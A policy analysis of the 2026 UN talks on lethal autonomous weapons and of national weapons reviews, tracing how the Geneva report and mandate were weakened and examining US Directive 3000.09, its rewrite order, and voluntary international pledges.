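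The group's last session ended on 4 September. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that most countries at the meeting supported the draft, but the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. The United States had also made formal diplomatic approaches to at least six governments to win support for its position. One diplomat took this as a sign that the Americans were trying to reach consensus.

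On the final day, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document, with the UN cameras off and civil society observers outside the room. The Washington Post reconstructed the session from documents and accounts from three people familiar with it, and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises the Post's findings. The two delegations removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch found that the final report also omitted traceability, explainability, and references to the design and development of autonomous weapons. The report narrowed the legal framework from international law in general to international humanitarian law, which matters for police use because human rights law governs it.

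The group adopted the report by consensus that night. A week later its chair presented the report to a preparatory meeting for the November conference. In the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France welcomed the result but listed further gaps, and Austria complained of "fundamental changes" that a few delegations had brought at the last minute.

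| Safeguard | December 2025 text | What happened by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability and reliability | No separate requirement | In the July draft; the US and Russia removed it on the last day |
| Traceability and explainability | No separate requirement | In the July draft; absent from the final report |
| Human review of AI-identified targets | A human should assess legal obligations | The US and Russia removed a specific requirement on the last day |
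| Ethical considerations | States should give them due regard | The US and Russia removed them on the last day |
| Use only against military objects | States should ensure this | Absent from the July draft |
| Legal review of modified weapons | States should ensure this | Absent, according to France |
| No major change of mission by the weapon itself | States should ensure this | Absent, according to France |

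Some of these losses are smaller than they look. For example, the draft set no threshold for reliability, so each state would have decided for itself whether its weapons were reliable enough. Losing traceability is more serious, because an investigator needs a record of what the software did before a strike. Even so, Human Rights Watch judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

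### A looser definition

The report also changed which weapons the rules would cover. Paragraph 25 describes weapons and other components "operating together". The combination must be "capable" of finding, choosing and attacking a target without an operator stepping in, and the attack must be of a kind that "results in loss of life". The legal scholar Aurel Sari examines this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

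Under the earlier phrase "functionally integrated", a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery did not count, because the battery can fire without it. The chair thought that "operating together" meant much the same. Sari doubts this, because modern forces link many sensors, computers and launchers in networks. Different machines may spot, confirm and attack the target from one engagement to the next, so it is not always possible to say in advance which machines make up the weapon. Equipment that merely might contribute to an autonomous attack could then need a legal review as part of a weapon.

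Sari also thinks that the word "capable" broadens the scope significantly. But the December text already covered systems that "can" select and engage targets, so the looser idea of a combination seems to be the larger change. The reference to loss of life could narrow the scope. The December text covered weapons used only against objects, but a system that can only destroy incoming missiles might now fall outside the definition. A gun that can also shoot down a crewed aircraft would probably still count.

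On the last afternoon, the chair explained on the record how he read the definition, according to a United Nations transcript. He said that whether a system meets it depends on the system's capability, not its intended purpose. He also distinguished a class of targets from a "specific group of targets". The definition applies if humans choose a class and the system decides which members of it to attack. A specific group is one that the people planning the attack have picked out, such as a particular formation. This implies that a weapon sent against such a group may fall outside the definition.

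### One munition under both texts

A loitering munition is a drone that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose a commander launches one over farmland measuring four kilometres by five, set to attack any tank. It has one warhead and disables itself if it finds nothing within 30 minutes.

The December text covers this munition because the software chooses the tank. The commander must first ask whether the munition's effects can be anticipated and limited. If the area is empty apart from enemy vehicles, they probably can. If farmers are still driving tractors there, the answer depends on how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank and how well the army has tested it.

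The munition easily meets the recommended limits. It attacks one type of target, for at most 30 minutes, within 20 square kilometres, and only once. Nobody can recall it, but the text accepts self-deactivation as an alternative. A tank is a military object. A military lawyer could approve the attack unless the tests were poor or civilians were nearby.

But the same clauses would let the army extend the search to 30 hours and 2,000 square kilometres if it believed it could still foresee the effects. It could also release 200 munitions at once. The text does not make clear whether the limit on engagements applies to each munition or to the whole attack.

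Under the September report, an instruction to attack any tank still brings the munition within the definition. The result may be different if the commander has identified a particular column of six tanks and sends the munition against it. In practice, the munition may recognise the column only by its location, so the difference between "the tanks at this crossroads" and "any tank near this crossroads" depends on how small a search area the commander sets and how long the munition waits. In 30 minutes the column could drive away and other vehicles could take its place. The definition might cover the munition anyway, because the chair emphasises capability and the munition can still search for any tank. Two governments could disagree in good faith about whether the definition applies.

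The report no longer requires the munition to be predictable and reliable. It still requires compliance with IHL, which implicitly keeps part of the deleted requirement, because a commander can hardly foresee what erratic software will do. Italy welcomed the remaining guidance on human control as measures that put the concept into practice, while Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply it. Limits on time and area were already only advice in December.

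The deleted requirement for human review could have made a bigger difference. If it applied to the munition's own choices, an operator would have to check each tank before the strike. That would prevent some mistakes, but only while the radio link held.

Suppose the munition hits a tractor and kills the driver. Villagers can photograph the wreck, and an outside investigator may be able to identify the munition from its fragments. Only the army knows what the software was set to find, where it was allowed to search and when it was supposed to stop. The December text would require the army to investigate itself, but neither text requires the army to keep the records that would explain the mistake, so even an honest inquiry might fail.

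### Is existing law enough?

All governments in the talks accept that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether its general rules give enough guidance. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions or prohibitions. It argued that autonomous weapons have big advantages that could significantly reduce harm. Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose the form of control.

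The United States also regards IHL as an adequate framework and prefers something closer to guidelines than to a treaty. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. At the preparatory meeting, the American delegation praised the new definition and the paragraphs on human control. It asked for a multi-year mandate, more meetings and specialised subgroups, and proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law, as a confidence-building measure.

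There is a reasonable case for this position. The duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions in attack apply to any weapon, including those not yet invented. A detailed treaty could become outdated or prevent armies from using a system that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers. India shares some of these concerns. It called the September report a strong foundation but warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research. It wanted the experts to continue deliberating and opposed a parallel process elsewhere. Le Poidevin lists India, Russia and Türkiye among the supporters of the American view.

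Türkiye gave the most detailed reservations, at the same United Nations session where the chair explained the definition. It did not want the group's work to become a step towards a binding instrument. It accepted the word "must" only where it restates obligations that a state already has, and pointed out that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It also said that references to human control should not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, and stated for the record that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. No delegation had asked for a code-review authority at that session, but Türkiye evidently wanted to rule out anything that might lead to one.

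China's position is harder to classify because its short statement at the preparatory meeting neither demanded a treaty nor ruled one out. China supported the "continuous development of rules" for emerging technologies within the CCW and hoped for a mandate that all parties could accept.

Supporters of a treaty argue that governments did not design the laws of war for automated targeting. Austria warned that, without common rules, a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. The munition example supports that concern, because two armies could apply the same rule and permit very different attacks. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept a mix of legal obligations and political commitments.

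The sceptics are right about much of the December text. A ban on weapons that cannot comply with the law adds little to existing law. A protocol that contained only such rules would mainly give governments a shared vocabulary. The case for a treaty is stronger if it includes rules that go beyond existing law, and the ICRC has proposed two.

One proposed rule would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the Ottawa Convention's definition of a landmine. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. They would have to distinguish an active fighter from a civilian and from a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also expects them to spread to police forces,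 armed groups and criminals.

The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank's status is much less likely to change. Together, the two rules would leave missile defence and the anti-tank munition legal, even though the munition kills the tank's crew, but would forbid a drone that searches a trench for soldiers.

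These proposals would change what armies can do, so they would meet more resistance. An army facing massed infantry might see autonomous weapons that target people as its best defence, much as Finland came to see landmines. The bans would be clearer than a general duty of human control but not much easier to verify, since a wrecked drone may not show whether a person or software chose its target.

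*A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, an article published by Transformer, argues that a "ban or bust" debate may hide how much governments already agree on. The September consensus offers some support for this, but Türkiye insisted that the agreed wording creates no new obligations. The states that most dislike a treaty could accept the text on that condition, so the consensus is limited evidence of agreement.

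### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

On 22 October, 50 states, including Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, called for a strict negotiating mandate. Under the plan, which came from a group led by Ireland, experts would meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), another summary of the Guardian's reporting. The United Kingdom did not support the call.

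The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes this as a dispute over the rights of observers. When the delegates turned to autonomous weapons, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to finish within a year.

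*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the proposed mandate changed over the last two days. Løvold sympathises with the pro-treaty states, but the sequence of drafts still shows how the consensus rule worked.

| Time | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
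| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

By two in the morning the majority had given up the promise of a treaty and settled for an "instrument", which may or may not be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. The majority then gave up both terms, and the session ended shortly before five.

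The expert group has a mandate for 2027 and 2028. According to the legal news service Jurist, it will draft the instrument and recommend whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties will decide only after the drafting is complete, and any one of them can block a protocol. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the compromise a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

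Both reactions are understandable. The new mandate is to produce an instrument, rather than only the elements of one as before. But a non-binding set of guidelines would fully satisfy the new mandate, and that is close to what the United States wanted from the start.

Published counts of the treaty's supporters measure different things. By August 2026, more than 70 states, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). Midway through the conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the coalition counts 130 states in favour worldwide and about a dozen opponents, including the United States, Israel and Russia. All three figures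 come from a campaign for a treaty, and none measures how many states would join one without the major military powers.

### A treaty outside the consensus forum

Løvold concludes that governments serious about protecting people will have to pursue rules elsewhere. They could invite willing states to a separate negotiation, as Canada did for landmines, or work through the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly has already begun to discuss military AI more broadly. In June 2026 its members held a three-day exchange in Geneva, which the United States did not attend, according to Klare (2026). It covered AI tools for targeting and decision-making, most of which fall outside the CCW group's definition of a weapon. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) had warned that states might be missing an opportunity to bring the two discussions together.

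A separate negotiation could adopt the ICRC's additions without Russian or American consent, and it could move faster. A clear ban might also create a stigma that influences countries outside the treaty, as the landmine ban influenced the United States for some years. If arms producers such as France, Germany, Italy and Brazil took part, a ban on transfers could affect the market.

It is far from certain that states would move the talks outside the CCW. France told the preparatory meeting that it would accept a weaker mandate if that preserved consensus. Even South Africa, which wanted treaty negotiations, cautioned against moving them outside the CCW because competing forums could deepen divisions. South Korea wanted all the major states involved. Russia also called discussion in other forums counterproductive, although its veto in the CCW gives it an obvious reason to prefer that forum.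 To make progress within the convention, Panama suggested exploring Article 8, which covers amendments and additional protocols. It also proposed cutting the expert group's meetings to five days if the group would only repeat old discussions.

The absence of the leading military powers would harm a ban on autonomous weapons more than it harmed the mine ban. Clearing old minefields helped civilians regardless of what Russia did, but a ban on autonomous weapons would have no comparable benefit in countries that do not own them. Its members would give up weapons that a rival might use against them, and the withdrawals from the mine ban show that a nearby threat can lead countries to stop accepting that risk.

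The new mandate also makes an early start to a rival process less likely, because hesitant governments can say that the experts should finish their work in 2028 first. A treaty among willing states therefore looks more useful for setting a standard than for restraining the armies that are furthest ahead. It would also need a way to check compliance, because the ICRC's two clauses contain none. Its drafters could borrow the mine ban's procedures and add a duty to preserve the record of each autonomous attack.

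## National weapons reviews, the US directive and the pledges built on them

The draft rules from Geneva would leave each state to judge its own autonomous weapons, as states have done with other weapons for decades. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to check whether a new weapon is lawful. The United States never joined the protocol, but it conducts legal reviews as a matter of policy and since 2012 has also had a separate approval procedure for autonomous weapons. It later promoted a similar approach abroad through a voluntary declaration. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the American procedure within 90 days.

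### How a weapons review works

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts any new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article doesn't prescribe a procedure, so practice varies, but a thorough review has fairly predictable stages.

A weapons review begins when the armed forces decide what they want a weapon to do, or which foreign product they might buy. They send lawyers in the defence ministry a description of the weapon, its intended targets and any test results. In some countries the lawyers work alone, while others convene a committee with engineers, doctors and serving officers because a lawyer can't assess a wound or an error rate without help.

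The lawyers first look for a treaty that bans the weapon outright, as the 1995 protocol bans blinding lasers. If they find none, they consider whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, whether troops could direct it at a military target and limit its effects, and whether it would do severe and lasting damage to the environment. They judge the weapon by how the armed forces expect to use it, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could murder a prisoner with it.

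The reviewers may approve the weapon, approve it with restrictions, reject it or demand a different design. The armed forces write any restrictions into manuals and rules of engagement. A careful ministry repeats the review before it signs a production contract, before the weapon enters service and after any significant modification. A state that buys a weapon abroad has to review it again, because the seller may have signed different treaties.

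Autonomous weapons are harder to review. With an ordinary missile, the lawyers can leave the choice of target to the commander who fires it. If software makes part of that choice, the lawyers have to judge months or years in advance how well it will choose. Suppose a ministry is reviewing a munition that searches for tanks, and tests show that the software mistakes a tractor for a tank 2 per cent of the time. In an empty desert the error hardly matters. On farmland where the munition passes 50 tractors before it meets a tank, the chance that it attacks one of them is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, if the errors are independent. The reviewers might therefore approve the munition only for areas without civilian vehicles.

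### Few governments show their results

More than 170 states, including China and Russia, are parties to the protocol. Researchers have generally found only about twenty standing review procedures. Other governments may review weapons informally, and some import so few that they have never set up a review office. Sweden and the United States both began systematic reviews in 1974, three years before states adopted the protocol.

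Published results are rarer still. The protocol doesn't require a state to publish its reviews or report them to anyone. A few American reviews of small arms and ammunition have appeared in print, but they show little about how a ministry would assess targeting software. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often reviewers reject a weapon, and would struggle to distinguish a ministry that approves everything from one that quietly stops its worst projects at the design stage.

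### Software that changes after approval

Reviewers approve a weapon as it was when they examined it. Suppose the developer of the tank-hunting munition releases new software every week. One version is better at finding camouflaged tanks but mistakes 6 per cent of tractors for tanks. That version raises the chance of attacking a tractor on the same farmland from 64 to 95 per cent, but the approval is still based on the old tests.

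Repeating the tests every week would be a large task. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate for one kind of vehicle is below 2 per cent, testers need 149 encounters in a row without a mistake. Ten kinds of civilian vehicle in four kinds of weather would require 5,960 such encounters for each release. Only simulation could supply that many, and a simulation contains only the vehicles its designers thought to include. Software that keeps learning in the field is harder still to test, because each copy may come to behave differently from the one tested.

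Lawyers and engineers have proposed several remedies. A ministry could treat the review as a continuing duty and reopen it whenever monitoring shows a change in performance. It could also approve a range of changes in advance, so that an update adding pictures of a familiar tank would need only automated tests, while one adding a new type of target would go back to the lawyers. The simplest remedy is to forbid learning during operations and release updates only after tests. All of these require someone to decide which changes are large enough to matter, and the people who know most about an update are usually the engineers who want to release it. The Geneva draft once advised states to review modified weapons, but France found no such provision in the September 2026 report.

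### Which American weapons need senior approval

The United States has the most detailed public procedure of this kind. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons and the armed forces to test all of them, but it does not ban them.

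The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as the Geneva text does. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive distinguishes a specific group from a general class of targets, as the chair of the Geneva talks did in September 2026. This may help to explain why the American delegation praised the definition at the talks.

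Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The table shows how the rules apply to some typical weapons.

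| Weapon | Senior approval |
|---|---|
| Munition that searches an area for any tank | Required |
| Supervised sentry gun that selects and shoots people | Required |
| Munition that can attack only the tanks an operator has chosen | Exempt as semi-autonomous |
| Supervised ship's gun that intercepts incoming missiles | Exempt as local defence against objects |
| Supervised gun that protects a deployed drone boat against attacking drones | Exempt as defence of an uncrewed vehicle |
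| Jammer that selects enemy radars without using physical force | Exempt as non-lethal |
| Mines, cyber weapons, and software that is not a weapon system | Outside the directive |

The exemption for local defence means senior officials do not have to approve every missile defence system. But these systems can still kill friendly forces when people supervise them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries operated by soldiers shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

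A munition that can attack either a column its operator has chosen or any tank it finds does not qualify as semi-autonomous. The directive requires senior approval for weapons with both modes, and commanders must also get approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that would end its exemption. These rules close the obvious loophole on paper, but the difference between the modes may be a software setting, so compliance depends on the army's own records and discipline.

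The last row of the table matters more as targeting software spreads. A program that recommends a thousand targets for officers to approve may influence more deaths than any single munition, but the directive does not cover it unless it is part of a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, proposes treating the whole software-driven kill chain as a weapon system. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the existing definitions instead. The CSIS approach would bring much more software under review, but reviewers would have to decide where a networked weapon ends, the same difficulty Sari found in the Geneva definition.

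### The tests and the waiver

Before development starts, the approving officials must verify seven points. For example, the design must let operators exercise judgement over the use of force, and the weapon must be able to finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. The design and the plan for using the weapon must also account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A preliminary legal review must be complete at this stage, and a full one before the weapon enters service.

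By then the armed forces must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The testers must look for unexpected behaviour and check that trained operators can understand the controls. They must also show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct faults. This last requirement is sensible, but engineers who can reprogram the system that quickly could also change it faster than it can be reviewed.

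The directive addresses that problem in two ways. Any change after the main operational test must be tested again to show that critical safety features still work, using automated tools and simulation wherever feasible. A modified weapon also needs new senior approval if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that the officials approved. Because the comparison is with the approved weapon rather than the previous version, a series of small changes should eventually trigger a new review, but the directive sets no numerical threshold for a substantial difference. A working group of lawyers, testers and policy officials can advise on whether a weapon needs approval, at the armed forces' request.

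The tests also aim for an acceptable level of risk rather than the lowest possible one. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This is realistic for an army, since the only way to eliminate the risk is never to fire the weapon. But the definition also lets the officials who want the weapon help decide how many unintended attacks are acceptable.

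The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver can last. The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to report waivers to the congressional defence committees, with the reasons and expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The public and foreign governments may not learn of these waivers.

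Early research needs no approval, and in 2023 Breaking Defense pointed out that the most advanced American projects, such as the Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still at that stage. Before the directive was revised that year, no part of the department had triggered the full review, as Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The directive may have discouraged some projects in its first decade, but its central procedure was untested.

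### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under the directive's central standard, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require an operator to approve each attack. A commander who knows the weapon, sets its search area and releases it may have exercised enough judgement, even if the software selects the target an hour later.

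The standard is loose for a practical reason. Missile defence and a strike on a city call for different kinds of supervision, and a rule that required a person to approve every shot would make missile defence impossible. But the looseness also makes the standard hard to breach, because two officials could set very different limits for the same weapon and both call them appropriate.

Other governments have chosen their own wording, and The Cove, an Australian Army website, collects several examples. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and add that clear human responsibility shall apply. At the Geneva talks in September 2025, a group of 42 states called for "meaningful human control", but Australia did not join them. "Meaningful" sounds stricter than "appropriate", but under either word it is unclear whether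 a soldier may launch the munition and leave.

A draft defence bill in the US Senate would make the American standard more concrete. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the text, which the Armed Services Committee completed on 10 June 2026. The draft would put the existing review process into law and require systems to allow for supervision, intervention and manual control. Systems would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the department would maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Much of this came from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would also sort systems by the level of human judgement needed to reduce the risks to American personnel and civilians.

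The duty to keep records would fill a gap in the Geneva report. But the committee's text was only a draft, and it endorsed the Pentagon's wider adoption of autonomous weapons. The House version was shorter and gave the department more discretion. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check that systems work as expected, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

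### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, buy from several suppliers and remove unnecessary barriers to deployment. It also forbids suppliers from disabling or altering systems that the government depends on. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, it replaces a Biden-era memorandum that had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates".

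The memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. The department must then review the directive every year. CSIS notes that this puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

No new directive was publicly known by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it. It cleared the 2023 version for public release, but the memorandum doesn't explicitly require it to publish the next one. Nobody outside the government can therefore say with confidence what has changed, or whether the 2023 rules still apply.

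The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it orders standard methods for testing them. But it never mentions human judgement over the use of force. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon could meet that definition even if nobody had considered a particular target before the attack, as long as somebody could correct the weapon afterwards.

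Two former officials cited in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* were fairly relaxed about the memorandum. Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, saw much more continuity than change and thought it reasonable to update the directive as technology develops. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's AI targeting project Maven, thought 90 days was enough for modest revisions but not for an overhaul. He warned that speed without proper testing was "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

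A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the pace in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces or civilians in countries that host American bases. A host government might respond by closing its bases or airspace. An enemy could also provoke such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had put into service too quickly. Gallego requested answers by 26 June, including whether the department's new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) first reported the letter.

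This argument rests on military self-interest, so it may persuade Pentagon officials more than an appeal to international law would. It also suggests that a government has reasons to test its weapons properly even if no rival does.

American conduct in Geneva makes it harder to tell where US policy is heading. The 2023 directive incorporates ethical principles that require military AI to be "traceable" and "reliable", and it requires technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain. A day after the deadline for replacing the directive, American diplomats helped to remove reliability from the Geneva report. The United States may have wanted to keep these standards at home without accepting them as international commitments, or it may have expected to relax them at home. The first explanation seems more likely, because the memorandum still lists reliability as a requirement.

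### A command for autonomous warfare

While the rewrite was pending, Hegseth announced a new headquarters to speed up the use of drones and robots, in a speech at the Quantico Marine base on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the 12th combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct forces from several services (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*).

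The plan was still at an early stage in December. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo dated 30 November that set a schedule, and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress by the end of December, choose a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027, and reach an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, and the Senate Armed Services Committee included permission for a similar command in its draft bill. The memo's signatories added that the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

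Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which would let it do some of what an army or navy does, such as acquiring equipment. Its approved mission emphasises building affordable uncrewed systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones. The 2023 directive makes the services and Special Operations Command responsible for testing their autonomous weapons and submitting them for approval. A new command that buys its own weapons would presumably need the same duty. Otherwise its role in the review would not be clearly defined, even though it has the strongest interest in deploying weapons quickly.

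### From an American directive to an international declaration

In February 2023, three weeks after revising the directive, the United States offered its approach to other governments as a voluntary statement, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By late 2024, about 58 states had endorsed it, including the United States but not China or Russia.

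Much of the declaration resembles the directive. It says governments should conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons, and train personnel to understand a system's limits. Military AI should have well-defined uses, be rigorously tested, and have documentation that relevant personnel can audit. Operators should be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. For software that keeps learning or updating, governments should check that critical safety features have not deteriorated. The declaration covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems that the directive leaves out.

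The pledge contains no complaints procedure and no common test, and no government has to show another its reviews. It probably most affects countries that want to work with the American armed forces and have no policy of their own, since they can copy a tested vocabulary without years of negotiation. A state that already planned to ignore these practices would lose little whether or not it signed.

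A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, developed alongside the declaration. The Netherlands launched the series with South Korea and hosted the first summit in The Hague. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners attend. The summits' documents have become more detailed, but support from the largest powers has declined.

| Summit | Document | Governments that endorsed it at the time | United States | China |
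|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

The Hague document mostly acknowledged the risks and called for further discussion. In Seoul, governments endorsed principles on human responsibility, legal compliance, testing and safeguards against misuse. The A Coruña text moved towards applying such principles, with measures such as risk assessments, training and clear chains of responsibility. Governments may have found it easier to support a discussion than instructions for their own ministries. Politics also changed between the meetings, so the fall from about 60 endorsements to 35 doesn't show that governments withheld support because the text was more detailed.

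Support has been broader in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions are not binding, so they don't require any ministry to change how it reviews weapons. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second resolution a year later arranged the Geneva exchange of June 2026. The Assembly has also passed resolutions on autonomous weapons each year since 2023. These votes show that most governments want a say in the rules.

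### What states without large AI industries ask for

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) gathered regional views in consultations before the 2024 Seoul summit. Participants from Africa, Asia and Latin America discussed the uses of military AI as well as its dangers. Many of their governments want it for border surveillance, disaster relief, logistics, or operations against armed groups and criminal networks. Participants asked for training, technical help and access to the technology, and worried that controls justified on safety grounds could also restrict civilian development.

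Their priorities differ. Latin American and Caribbean governments have pressed hard for binding rules, and more than 30 of them called for a treaty on autonomous weapons at a conference in Costa Rica in 2023. In parts of Africa and Asia, a more immediate worry than a clash between great powers is that armed groups will obtain cheap autonomous drones. Participants also raised the quality of data, because a model trained on vehicles, clothing and landscapes from elsewhere may make more mistakes in the country that buys it.

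Self-review is weaker when a state imports a weapon. A small state that buys an autonomous weapon abroad has a duty under Article 36 to review it, but the manufacturer may refuse to disclose the training data, the software or even the full test results. The buyer then has to rely on the seller's tests, which may have been run in a different climate against different vehicles. The US directive subjects exports to existing checks on security and technology disclosure, but doesn't require the buyer to complete its own legal review before a sale. Sellers could help without handing over the code by supplying error rates and letting buyers run local tests.

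Access also carries risks. Assistance that helps a ministry test a weapon can also help it use one, and wider sales make it more likely that weapons will reach the armed groups that these governments fear. But most importers would still buy the weapons if they were refused test data, and they would know less about what they were buying.

### Can states be trusted to judge themselves?

The best argument for self-review is that people inside a defence ministry have full access, so they can test the actual weapon against classified data on enemy vehicles and jamming without facing Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. Domestic reviewers can also work faster than a committee of states, and can approve a missile defence system while limiting the use of the same technology against people. The duty to review weapons under Article 36 has no exception for wartime.

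They also have some reason to be honest. Unreliable weapons hurt the army that uses them, and Gallego's letter shows how the United States could lose its bases abroad after an accident. This incentive works best for errors that hurt the army or its allies, and is weaker when the victims are civilians on the enemy's side, whose deaths investigators may never learn of.

The first objection to self-review is secrecy. When the Department of Defense announced the 2023 revision, it described itself as a "transparent global leader" in responsible military AI. Nine months later, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to identify any weapon that had gone through the review or would, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Officials might have good reasons to conceal a weapon's details, but those reasons do not obviously apply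 to the number of reviews, rejections and waivers. Publishing these totals each year would tell an enemy little and would at least show that the procedure is in use.

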